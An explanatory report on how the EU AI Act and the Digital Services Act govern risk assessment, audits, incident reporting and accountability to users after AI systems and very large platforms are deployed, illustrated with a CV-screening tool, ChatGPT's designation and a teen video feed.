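# Risk assessment and accountability to users after deployment under the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act

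## What are the two laws, and whom do they bind?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) are European Union (EU) regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, governs AI systems and the models inside them. The DSA, adopted in 2022, governs online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, which carry or store other people's material or help users find it. Both laws also apply to companies based outside the EU if they offer their systems or services to people inside it.

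The EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act each require some companies to keep assessing risks after the public has started using their products or services. A company can fall under one law, both or neither. Two examples help to distinguish the laws. In the first, a software company sells an employer a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and the employer uses it to decide whom to interview. In the second, OpenAI runs ChatGPT, a chatbot that can search the web before it answers.

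### The AI Act: rules for a product

The AI Act regulates software on the pattern of EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and medical devices. Before selling a product, a manufacturer must show that it meets the legal requirements and declare this by putting the CE mark on it. After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor the product for problems. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and moved several of its dates.

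A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. Article 3 defines these roles, and the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the definitions. The provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The applicants are neither; the Act calls them "affected persons", and they may never see the tool. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe at home is not a deroyer either, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The word "user" can therefore mean the employer or the person at home, whose legal positions are very different, and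 it does not naturally cover the applicant.

Most of the Act's duties after deployment concern high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside safety assessment before sale. AI inside a medical device is a typical example. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which the law firm Cooley summarises as including employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure.

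An Annex III system escapes the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that only converts CVs into a common file format might qualify. Under Article 6 in Osborne Clarke's text, the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which roughly means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically from their data, so a program that scores applicants would be unlikely to qualify. The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasons before the system goes on sale, register the system, and give the documentation to a national authority on request.

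The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks competently and which developers can build into many different systems. It distinguishes the model from the finished system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's general-purpose model. If another company built a CV-screening tool on the same model, it would be the provider of that tool but not of the model.

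### The DSA: rules for a service

Article 1 of the DSA, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) reproduces it, gives the law's aim as "a safe, predictable and trusted online environment" with effective protection for fundamental rights. The DSA applies general rules to online platforms of every size and a much heavier regime to the biggest. It has no equivalent of the CE mark.

The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to designate platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and to enforce the rules against them (Peers, 2026). The Act calls them "very large online platforms" and "very large online search engines"; "very large service" covers both. The Commission relies on user numbers that the companies themselves publish or declare. It made the first designations,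 of 17 platforms and two search engines, in April 2023 (Lacourt, 2023).

ChatGPT joined them on 31 August 2026, together with the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox, which brought the total to 28. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. It is the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The CV-screening tool falls outside that tier because an employer that ranks its own applicants is not running a platform or a search engine for the public, however many people apply.

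The two laws use the phrase "systemic risk" differently. In the DSA, it means a risk to society from the design or use of a very large service. The European Commission's announcement lists the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, on users' physical and mental well-being, on fundamental rights, on elections and on public security. In the AI Act, it means a risk specific to general-purpose models with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and it can spread through everything that other companies build on the models.

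ChatGPT can create systemic risks under both laws. If its search answers gave millions of voters the wrong polling date, that would be a systemic risk under the DSA, even if the underlying model were mediocre. If the model could help an amateur write dangerous malware, that could be a systemic risk under the AI Act, and the risk would also be present in other companies' products that use the model. The AI Act's high-risk rules are meant for cases like the CV-screening tool, which could treat thousands of applicants unfairly without creating a systemic risk under either law.

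### Who supervises what

Under the DSA, the Commission supervises compliance with the special rules for very large services. It shares wider enforcement with the Digital Services Coordinators, the national authorities responsible for the DSA in each member state. The coordinator involved depends on where the company has its main EU establishment. ChatGPT's is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, and Reddit's and Roblox's is the Dutch Authority for Consumers and Markets.

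Under the AI Act the ordinary supervisor is a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that already polices unsafe products. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has a narrower but important territory. It supervises general-purpose models. Article 75, as the European Union amended it in 2026, also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company that developed the model, or by another company in its group, with exceptions for some sensitive sectors and for AI in regulated products;
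- systems that are themselves a very large service or form part of one.

ChatGPT falls into both groups. Supervision of the CV-screening tool depends on who made the underlying model. If the vendor built the tool on another company's model, national authorities supervise both the vendor and the employer. If OpenAI sold such a tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, but the national authority would still supervise the employer, because the AI Office supervises deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the same corporate group. An applicant who wanted to complain could hardly tell from the rejection email which authority supervises which company.

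### Checks, audits and accountability

According to Osborne Clarke, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. For a CV-screening tool, one threshold might be the largest acceptable gap between the shares of men and women it recommends. The tool could pass and still go wrong a year later for reasons the provider did not anticipate, such as employers using it for jobs that the test data did not include, or half the applicants writing their CVs with a chatbot. Article 9 therefore also requires the provider to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life, drawing on post-market monitoring, which is the provider's ongoing collection and analysis of data on how the system performs in use.

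The DSA's heaviest duties almost always begin after launch, because the Commission can designate a service only once it has 45 million monthly users. Each year after designation, the company must assess its risks, mitigate them and undergo an audit.

The two laws also differ in who checks compliance. A company assessing itself knows things that no outsider does, but it has an interest in the result. An outside audit leaves the judgement to someone else, who may see only what the company shows them. The DSA requires both. Very large services must assess their own systemic risks, and an independent auditor checks their compliance every year. The AI Act relies much more on self-assessment than its product safety model might suggest. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems, such as face recognition, among Annex III systems, so the vendor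 of a CV-screening tool decides for itself whether the tool meets the requirements.

None of this yet amounts to accountability to users. Article 3 of the AI Act defines 70 terms, but accountability is not one of them, and in legal usage it often means accountability to a regulator. Sending a risk assessment to the Commission, for example, makes a company answerable to the Commission. For the people subject to a system, accountability has three parts: they are told what the system does and that it affects them, they can complain or contest the result, and the complaint can change something.

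The rejected applicant first needs to know that software ranked her. Second, she needs somebody at the employer who has to deal with her objection. Third, and hardest, the objection has to lead to a change. The employer might look at her application again, which helps only her, or the vendor might correct the fault that pushed her down the list, which helps everyone with a CV like hers. A ChatGPT user who reports a harmful answer has the same three needs. A form that sends a polite acknowledgement meets the second need but not the third.

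### What applies when

The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. The AI Act applies in part and will take full effect only in 2028, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's note *AI Act* (2025).

The table's DSA dates come from European Sources Online and the European Commission's announcements. The AI Act dates come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Cooley lists the original AI Act deadlines beside the new ones.

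| Law | Step | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Entry into force | 16 November 2022 | Unchanged |
| DSA | First very large services designated, with four months to comply | 25 April 2023 | Unchanged |
| DSA | Rules apply to all online intermediaries | 17 February 2024 | Unchanged |
| DSA | Extra duties begin for ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox | January 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI Act | Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | Unchanged |
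| AI Act | First prohibitions and staff training ("AI literacy") rules | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Act | Transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; enforcement begins for rules already in force | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| AI Act | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
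| AI Act | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI Act | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

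In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the Annex III rules would have applied.

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and national authorities needed for compliance were not ready. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to write standards for high-risk systems by August 2025 and missed the deadline. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. Without one, the vendor of a CV-screening tool must decide for itself how much bias testing is enough, and an inspector may later disagree. The European Commission describes standards as voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty". Member states were also late in setting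 up the national authorities that would supervise the rules. According to the European Union's recitals, keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs, and the changes leave the intended level of protection intact.

The main objection to the delay is that it leaves applicants, borrowers and pupils without the Act's high-risk safeguards for another 16 months, although data protection law still applies to companies that use hiring and credit tools. If standards are voluntary, vendors could have met the requirements without them, at more expense and with less certainty.

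Some of the delay's effects will also continue after it ends. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if the system's design later changes significantly. One lawful sale before that date is enough, so a vendor that sells the first copy of a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies in 2029 with no additional obligations. A later start date therefore means more exempt systems. How many more is hard to predict, because vendors revise AI products often and many older tools may lose the exemption that way. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". Article 3, in Osborne Clarke's text, defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan when it first assessed the system against the Act's requirements, and that either affects the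 system's compliance with them or alters its intended purpose. A vendor could still argue that routine retraining falls short of this. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but tools that only private employers use have no such deadline.

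## What must a very large service do each year under the DSA?

The yearly cycle of assessment, mitigation, audit and publication begins four months after the Commission notifies a company of its service's designation and continues until the designation ends. Most of the rules are in Articles 34 to 42 of the DSA, in the adopted text from the Council of the European Union.

For example, a video platform popular with teenagers might want to add an endless feed, where a new video starts as soon as the last one ends. Software chooses each video by predicting what will keep that particular viewer watching.

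### Assessing the risks

Systemic risks under Article 34 include those that come only from the way people use a service. If teenagers invent a dangerous challenge and film themselves doing it, the platform has to consider the risk even though none of its engineers planned for it. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
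- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

In the last three groups, foreseeable effects count as well as actual ones, so the platform cannot wait for the first injured teenager.

The company must examine how five parts of its business influence these risks: its recommender systems (the software that chooses what each person sees) and other algorithms, its content moderation, its terms and conditions, its selection of advertisements and its use of data. For the endless feed, it would need to assess whether a teenager who pauses on one diet video will get a hundred more, and whether moderators can remove a harmful video before the feed has shown it to thousands of people. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, for instance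 by networks of fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages, since a platform may moderate less well in Maltese than in French.

The first risk assessment is due on the day the duties begin, and the company must repeat it at least once a year. It must also make an assessment before it launches any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining systemic risk* that this clause "turns a product launch into a regulatory event". For example, the TikTok Lite app had a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching the scheme without the assessment, and TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU (Albert, 2024, *DSA risk assessment reports*).

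### Reducing the risks

Article 35 requires mitigation measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and that fit the specific risks the company has found. It lists eleven kinds of measure the company can choose from, such as redesigning the interface, adapting the recommender system, changing how moderators work and adding age checks or parental controls. The article does not require the company to eliminate a risk entirely.

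The required qualities can conflict. A pop-up that suggests a break after three hours of watching is proportionate, but teenagers may dismiss it. Barring everyone under 18 would be more effective but much harder to justify. The company must also consider how a measure affects people's rights. A filter that removes every video mentioning self-harm would also remove videos in which people describe their recovery. For the endless feed, the company might sensibly turn off autoplay for minors and stop the recommender from showing many similar diet videos in a row.

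### The independent audit

The yearly audit covers the company's duties under the DSA, including those on risk assessment and mitigation. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit this conflict, Article 37 bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor also may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so in the following 12, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

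The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for auditors. They must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence in their conclusions. Their evidence must be relevant, sufficient and, in their professional judgement, reliable. If they examine only a sample of the platform's data, they must choose it without interference from the company and justify its size in the report. The sample should represent the whole audited period and account for personalisation, changes to the service, and concerns about groups such as minors. For example, checking only what the endless feed shows adults would reveal little about its effect on 14-year-olds.

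Auditors must always test the company's internal controls, meaning the checks that the company runs on itself, and analyse information about how its algorithms work. Article 10 requires tests of the algorithms themselves only if the auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance or decides that tests are necessary. On the video platform, an auditor could confirm that the company's weekly check for self-harm videos takes place every week without ever opening a test account as a 14-year-old to see what the feed shows. A recital (part of the explanatory preamble) recommends tests in simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties of their own.

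Before the audit begins, the company also gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. Suppose the video platform considers its feed safe if fewer than one in 1,000 videos recommended to minors break its rules. An auditor who thinks that threshold is too lenient can say so, but if the platform meets it, the Commission's rules point towards a favourable conclusion with a remark attached. Article 13 of those rules gives the auditor more independence over the risk assessment. The auditor must judge whether the company identified and assessed its risks appropriately, and check whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected.

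The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative. Readers therefore learn very little from the overall opinion, because it would be negative both for a platform that neglected child safety and for one with gaps in its register of advertisements. To find out how well a platform assessed and reduced its risks, they have to look at the conclusions on Articles 34 and 35.

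If the auditor's overall opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must make recommendations and suggest a timetable. Within one month of receiving them, the company must adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

### Compliance officers and publication

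Article 41 requires the company to have a compliance function, made up of one or more compliance officers, that is independent of its business operations. The officers check that the company identifies its risks and takes adequate measures, and they organise the audit. The head of the function reports directly to the company's management body and can warn it about risks. Nobody can remove the head without that body's approval, which gives the head some protection from other managers but not from the management body itself. The management body must also review the company's approach to systemic risk at least once a year.

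Article 42 requires the company to send its risk assessment, its mitigation measures, the audit report and any implementation report to the Commission and the national Digital Services Coordinator as soon as they are complete. It must publish them all within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information and anything that could endanger security or harm users from the published versions, but it must give the regulators the full versions and its reasons for each cut. The European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* says that such cuts should be exceptional and that no company can declare a whole report confidential.

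The yearly deadline for the services designated first falls at the end of November. Scott and Jahangir (2026) analysed the latest round on 1 December 2026, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, and called the reports "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand".

### From launch to publication

Suppose that the video platform's yearly deadlines fall on 31 August, close to those of the first designated services, and that it launches the endless feed on 1 October 2026.

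| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 October 2026 | Company | Decide whether the feed is likely to have a critical impact and, if so, assess its risks | Commission and national coordinator |
| 31 August 2027 | Company | Complete the yearly assessment of the whole service, including the feed | Commission and national coordinator |
| 31 August 2027 | Auditor | Deliver the audit report | Company, then Commission and national coordinator |
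| 30 September 2027 | Company | Adopt an implementation report, if the opinion is not "positive" | Commission and national coordinator |
| 30 November 2027 | Company | Publish the reports | Everyone |

Teenagers start using the feed in October 2026, and their parents may first read about its risks 14 months later. The delay depends heavily on the launch date. If the platform launched the feed in August 2027 and included it in that month's assessment, the public could read about it roughly three months later. The audit could still take much longer to appear, because the audited period might end in May to give the auditor time to write the report. A feed launched in July 2027 would then fall into the next audit period, and the public would not see that audit until November 2028.

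The pre-launch assessment could in principle shorten the wait, since the company must finish it before anyone uses the feature. According to the Commission's Q&A, companies must send these extra assessments to regulators once they are complete, but the Q&A gives no separate date for publishing them. When the first reports came out in 2024, Albert noted it was unclear whether companies would publish the extra assessments separately or include them in the yearly report.

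The delay allows companies to publish everything together, which the Commission says lets readers compare what a company says about its risks with what the auditor found. But it also prevents outsiders from challenging the company's reasoning while a feature is new and still easy to change.

The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) describes how the Commission withheld the first risk assessment of the social network X. The Commission received the assessment on 14 September 2023 and refused a journalist's request for a copy, made 12 days later. In December 2023 it opened a formal investigation of X, based partly on the assessment, but X published a redacted version only on 27 November 2024, more than 14 months after submitting it. The Commission argued, among other things, that public reactions could interfere with the auditors'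 work. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was not persuaded. In her view, the DSA's publication deadline does not stop the Commission from releasing a report earlier on request, and refusing without examining the individual document was maladministration.

The delay in X's case was longer than normal for a yearly assessment because it concerned the first cycle. According to the Commission's Q&A, companies do not have to publish the assessment from their first year at all, since no audit report exists yet to accompany it. The duties for ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox begin in January 2027, and their first audit reports are due about a year later, so the public may have to wait until about April 2028 for any risk assessment from them. Each company could publish sooner, as the Commission encourages.

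### How continuous is the duty?

Eder (2024), in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, describes the risk assessments as requiring a "proactive and continuous form of governance", a phrase from earlier scholarship. Some of the duties do apply all year, including the duty to mitigate risks and the compliance officers' duty to monitor the company. Each audited period must begin where the previous one ended, so the audits cover the whole year. A company may also adopt regular monitoring as a mitigation measure. If it sets a timetable for that monitoring, the auditor checks whether the company kept to it.

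The company must assess its risks every year. Between these annual assessments, Article 34 expressly requires a new one only for a launch by the company. Suppose that in February 2027 a group of adults discovers that commenting on certain videos makes the endless feed lead them to children's accounts. The platform has launched nothing, so Article 34 does not expressly require a new assessment before August. Article 35 still requires effective mitigation, but it ties the measures to the risks that the company has identified, and the company may not have identified this one. Under Article 36, the Commission can also order an assessment during a crisis, but only in extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. Few problems on a video platform would qualify.

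Gradual change is another difficulty, because a platform may retrain its recommender many times between two yearly assessments. Each update may be too small to count as a new feature with a critical impact, but after 50 updates the feed may behave quite differently. Eder's phrase therefore describes the compliance officers' work better than the risk assessment. A platform could comply with the wording of Article 34 by doing one assessment a year and interpreting narrowly what counts as a launch.

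### What the law leaves undefined

That reading matters because the DSA does not define "critical impact". Auditors must check whether the company correctly identified the features that needed an assessment before launch, but the Commission's audit rules don't set a threshold either. The Commission's Q&A omits the word "critical" and refers to new functions that are likely to have "an impact" on the risks. Taken literally, that would cover almost every change to a recommender system. Endless play for teenagers seems a fairly clear case under either wording. A new button for sharing videos in private messages is less clear, and the company is the first to decide whether it needs an assessment.

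The DSA requires companies to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but it doesn't specify how to measure either. For example, a company could estimate the spread of harmful videos by counting them in a sample. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result depends on when the sample is taken. A sample taken before moderation shows what people try to upload, while one taken afterwards shows what viewers see. A platform that receives many violent videos but removes most of them could do badly on the first measure and well on the second. The paper concludes that no single method suits every service and every risk.

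Eder defends some of this vagueness. A government can limit a factory's carbon emissions because scientists can measure the emissions and their effects, but there is no comparable measure of the harm that a video feed does to public debate. A regulator that decided what a healthy debate looks like would also be regulating speech, and elected governments have an interest in what voters say about them. Eder therefore wants the standards to develop over time through what he calls a "virtuous loop", in which companies publish assessments, civil society groups criticise them, and auditors and regulators make the companies respond.

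The argument is strongest for political speech and weaker for questions such as how much sleep teenagers lose to the endless feed, which researchers can measure without judging anyone's opinions. The feedback loop is also slow. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, must publish a yearly report on the main systemic risks and good ways to reduce them. According to Rijo, the first appeared on 18 November 2025, more than two years after the first companies had to complete their assessments. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of that report, calls for a clearer account of how the Board's various sources informed different parts of the report.

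The law also does not rank the rights that a company must protect. Article 34 lists seven in particular, including human dignity and consumer protection, and they often conflict. For example, the platform might ask every user for proof of age to keep children away from the endless feed. This would serve the rights of the child but reduce everyone's privacy somewhat, and adults without suitable documents could lose access to lawful videos. Article 35 requires the company to consider such effects but does not specify which right should prevail.

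### A decision tree for fundamental rights

*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) presents a free, browser-based toolkit meant to fill part of this gap. The toolkit is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. It covers the second of Article 34's four groups of risks, effects on fundamental rights. In eight steps, the user establishes whether the DSA's special rules apply, describes the service, divides it into subsystems, lists the people affected, identifies the risks, rates them, writes up the result and draws a diagram of it.

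An assessor using the toolkit on the endless feed would examine the recommender separately from the moderation system and the interface. The assessor would list the people the recommender affects, including those affected indirectly, such as a classmate who appears in a video but has no account. For each person and each right, the assessor would ask whether the recommender interferes with the right. If it does, the assessor would ask whether the interference has a clear legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim, much as EU courts do when they review limits on rights. The assessor would then rate how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the interference is, and how it affects people's well-being and finances.

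Two features of the toolkit seem particularly useful. It treats vulnerability as dependent on the situation, so an adult with an eating disorder may be more vulnerable to the feed than a 16-year-old who watches football. It also records the severity of a risk separately from the strength of the evidence, which keeps a severe risk with weak evidence from looking minor.

The team developed the toolkit through expert workshops of 4, 11 and 20 participants. It also had a language model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, answer the questions in the role of different institutions. The test case was AI tools that make sexualised images of people without their consent. All the simulated institutions found at least a moderate interference with children's rights, but they disagreed about non-discrimination. On a scale where 5 meant "extreme", the platform's compliance team gave a 2, the Commission a 3, the academic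 researcher a 4 and the campaign group a 5. Sekwenz and colleagues do not treat these scores as empirical evidence. Since one model played every role, the scores probably reflect how it portrays each institution more than how the real ones would answer. The exercise also exposed a badly worded question. The simulated compliance team rated "financial loss" as serious, apparently because it counted the platform's losses instead of the users'.

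An auditor can use such a record to find the exact question on which two assessors disagreed, but not to determine which of them was right, so the ranking of rights remains unsettled. None of the eight steps determines when a new feature needs an assessment before launch. The toolkit has not yet been tested in a real audit. Sekwenz and colleagues also acknowledge that dividing a platform into parts can hide risks that arise when the parts work together. For example, autoplay, a good recommender and late-night notifications might each receive a low score but together keep a 14-year-old awake until three in the morning.

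## What does the AI Act require once a system is in use?

The AI Act relies on companies to share information about high-risk systems with each other, and has no equivalent of the DSA's yearly cycle. The deployer monitors the system and warns the provider of problems. The provider looks for faults across all its customers, corrects them and reports the most serious ones to the authorities. The CV-screening tool is an example of how this should work once the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools in December 2027.

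Suppose a supermarket chain uses the tool to fill jobs in its stores. In one month it receives 2,000 applications, which the tool ranks, and recruiters read only the top 100. Nobody has noticed that the tool marks down any CV with a gap of more than six months, which mostly hurts people who stopped work to raise children or recover from an illness.

### What the employer must do

Article 26, in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, requires the supermarket to use the tool according to the vendor's instructions and to assign trained people with real authority to oversee it. The supermarket must also monitor the tool on the basis of those instructions, which gives the vendor a good deal of influence over what its customers look for. The supermarket must compare the shares of men and women on each shortlist if the instructions require it, but probably doesn't have to if they only require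 checking that the software reads CVs correctly.

The supermarket must keep the tool's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. A log entry might record that version 5.2 of the tool ranked a particular CV 1,412th on 3 March. An applicant who first suspects discrimination in November may find that the supermarket has already deleted that entry, unless another law required the supermarket to keep it longer.

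The supermarket's duties depend on how serious a problem looks. It must pass ordinary information about performance to the vendor "where relevant". If it has reason to think that the tool, even when used as instructed, puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at unreasonable risk, it must tell the vendor and the national authority without undue delay and stop using the tool. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor, and then the authority.

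These duties conflict with the employer's interests. The supermarket made the hiring decisions, so a warning about discrimination could be used as evidence against it. If it stops using the tool, its recruiters have to read 2,000 CVs. An employer with vague doubts therefore has some reason not to investigate them.

### What the vendor must do

The vendor's main duty after the sale is post-market monitoring. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* requires the vendor to monitor the tool actively and systematically, and to gather data that lets it check whether the tool still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the vendor must also analyse how the tool interacts with other AI systems. For a hiring tool, these might include the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

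The vendor can find faults that no single employer could. Suppose that 40 of the supermarket's 2,000 applicants have a long gap in their CVs. If the gap made no difference, about two of them would reach the top 100, but there would be roughly a one in eight chance that none did, so a shortlist with none proves very little. If the vendor has 50 customers of the same size, however, it should see about 100 such applicants across their shortlists, and seeing none would mean that something is wrong with the tool.

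Article 9 requires the vendor to manage risks continuously, which includes using the monitoring data to evaluate risks that it did not identify before the sale and updating its measures. The article covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or technical information for customers. The vendor can stop the tool from penalising gaps and warn employers against ignoring everyone below the top 100, but it cannot make the supermarket's recruiters read further down the list.

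If a vendor builds its tool on another company's model, an update to that model could change the rankings without the vendor knowing why. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply with the Act.

The vendor must include a monitoring plan in the tool's technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance, including a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. According to the Omnibus's recitals, this gives vendors more freedom to fit the monitoring to their own organisation. As a result, an inspector comparing hiring tools may find that each vendor measures different things. Vendors that wait for the guidance will have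 three months to use it before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools.

### Corrections and serious incidents

If the vendor has reason to think that the tool breaks the Act's rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct the tool, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it. The vendor must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the employers that use the tool. If the fault also creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the vendor must investigate the causes, together with any employer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities. Article 20 does not require anyone to tell the applicants whom the tool has already marked down, so they may never hear of the correction.

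The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

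The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. The practical guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* summarises these deadlines.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
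| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement includes, roughly, the same unlawful practice by the same company in at least three member states at once. A fault in a hiring tool sold across Europe could meet that description, so the vendor might have two days to report it instead of 15.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later, but must then immediately investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. The provider should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version, even though Article 20 requires it to correct the fault immediately.

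The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. If the AI Office supervises the tool, the vendor reports to the AI Office instead, under the new Article 75(1a). The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the country where the vendor or its legal representative is based. For example, if such a tool from an Irish vendor harms applicants in Portugal, the AI Office informs the Irish authority.

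For a hiring tool, the most relevant harm on the list is a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, which is also the hardest to recognise. A death is usually obvious, but a court might take years to decide whether marking down applicants with gaps in their CVs is unlawful, which depends on whom the practice disadvantages and whether the employer can justify it. The vendor could argue that it became aware of a breach only when the court ruled. The definition also sets no minimum scale for such breaches, so a single unlawful rejection might count if the definition is read literally.

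Lawyers and researchers have criticised this vagueness. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) raised the question of how companies could apply the threshold for a serious incident uniformly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. The Commission tried to clarify them in draft guidance issued on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft also explains how the duty fits with other EU reporting rules. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

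### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess how their use of a high-risk system will affect people's rights. This duty applies to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, such as private hospitals, for nearly all the uses listed in Annex III. It also applies to companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. A city council that hires bus drivers with the same tool as the supermarket must therefore do an assessment, while the supermarket need not, although the tool treats both sets of applicants in the same way.

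The council must make the assessment before it first uses the tool. It has to describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected and what specific harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the tool and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. As a public authority, the council must also register its use of the tool in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings.

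The council must update the assessment if it considers that any of these elements has changed or is out of date, but the Act sets no date for a review. If the council starts using the tool for teaching assistants as well as bus drivers, it should notice that different people are affected. But it may not notice if the vendor retrains the tool and the new version penalises gaps more heavily, because it relies on the vendor to detect the change through monitoring and report it.

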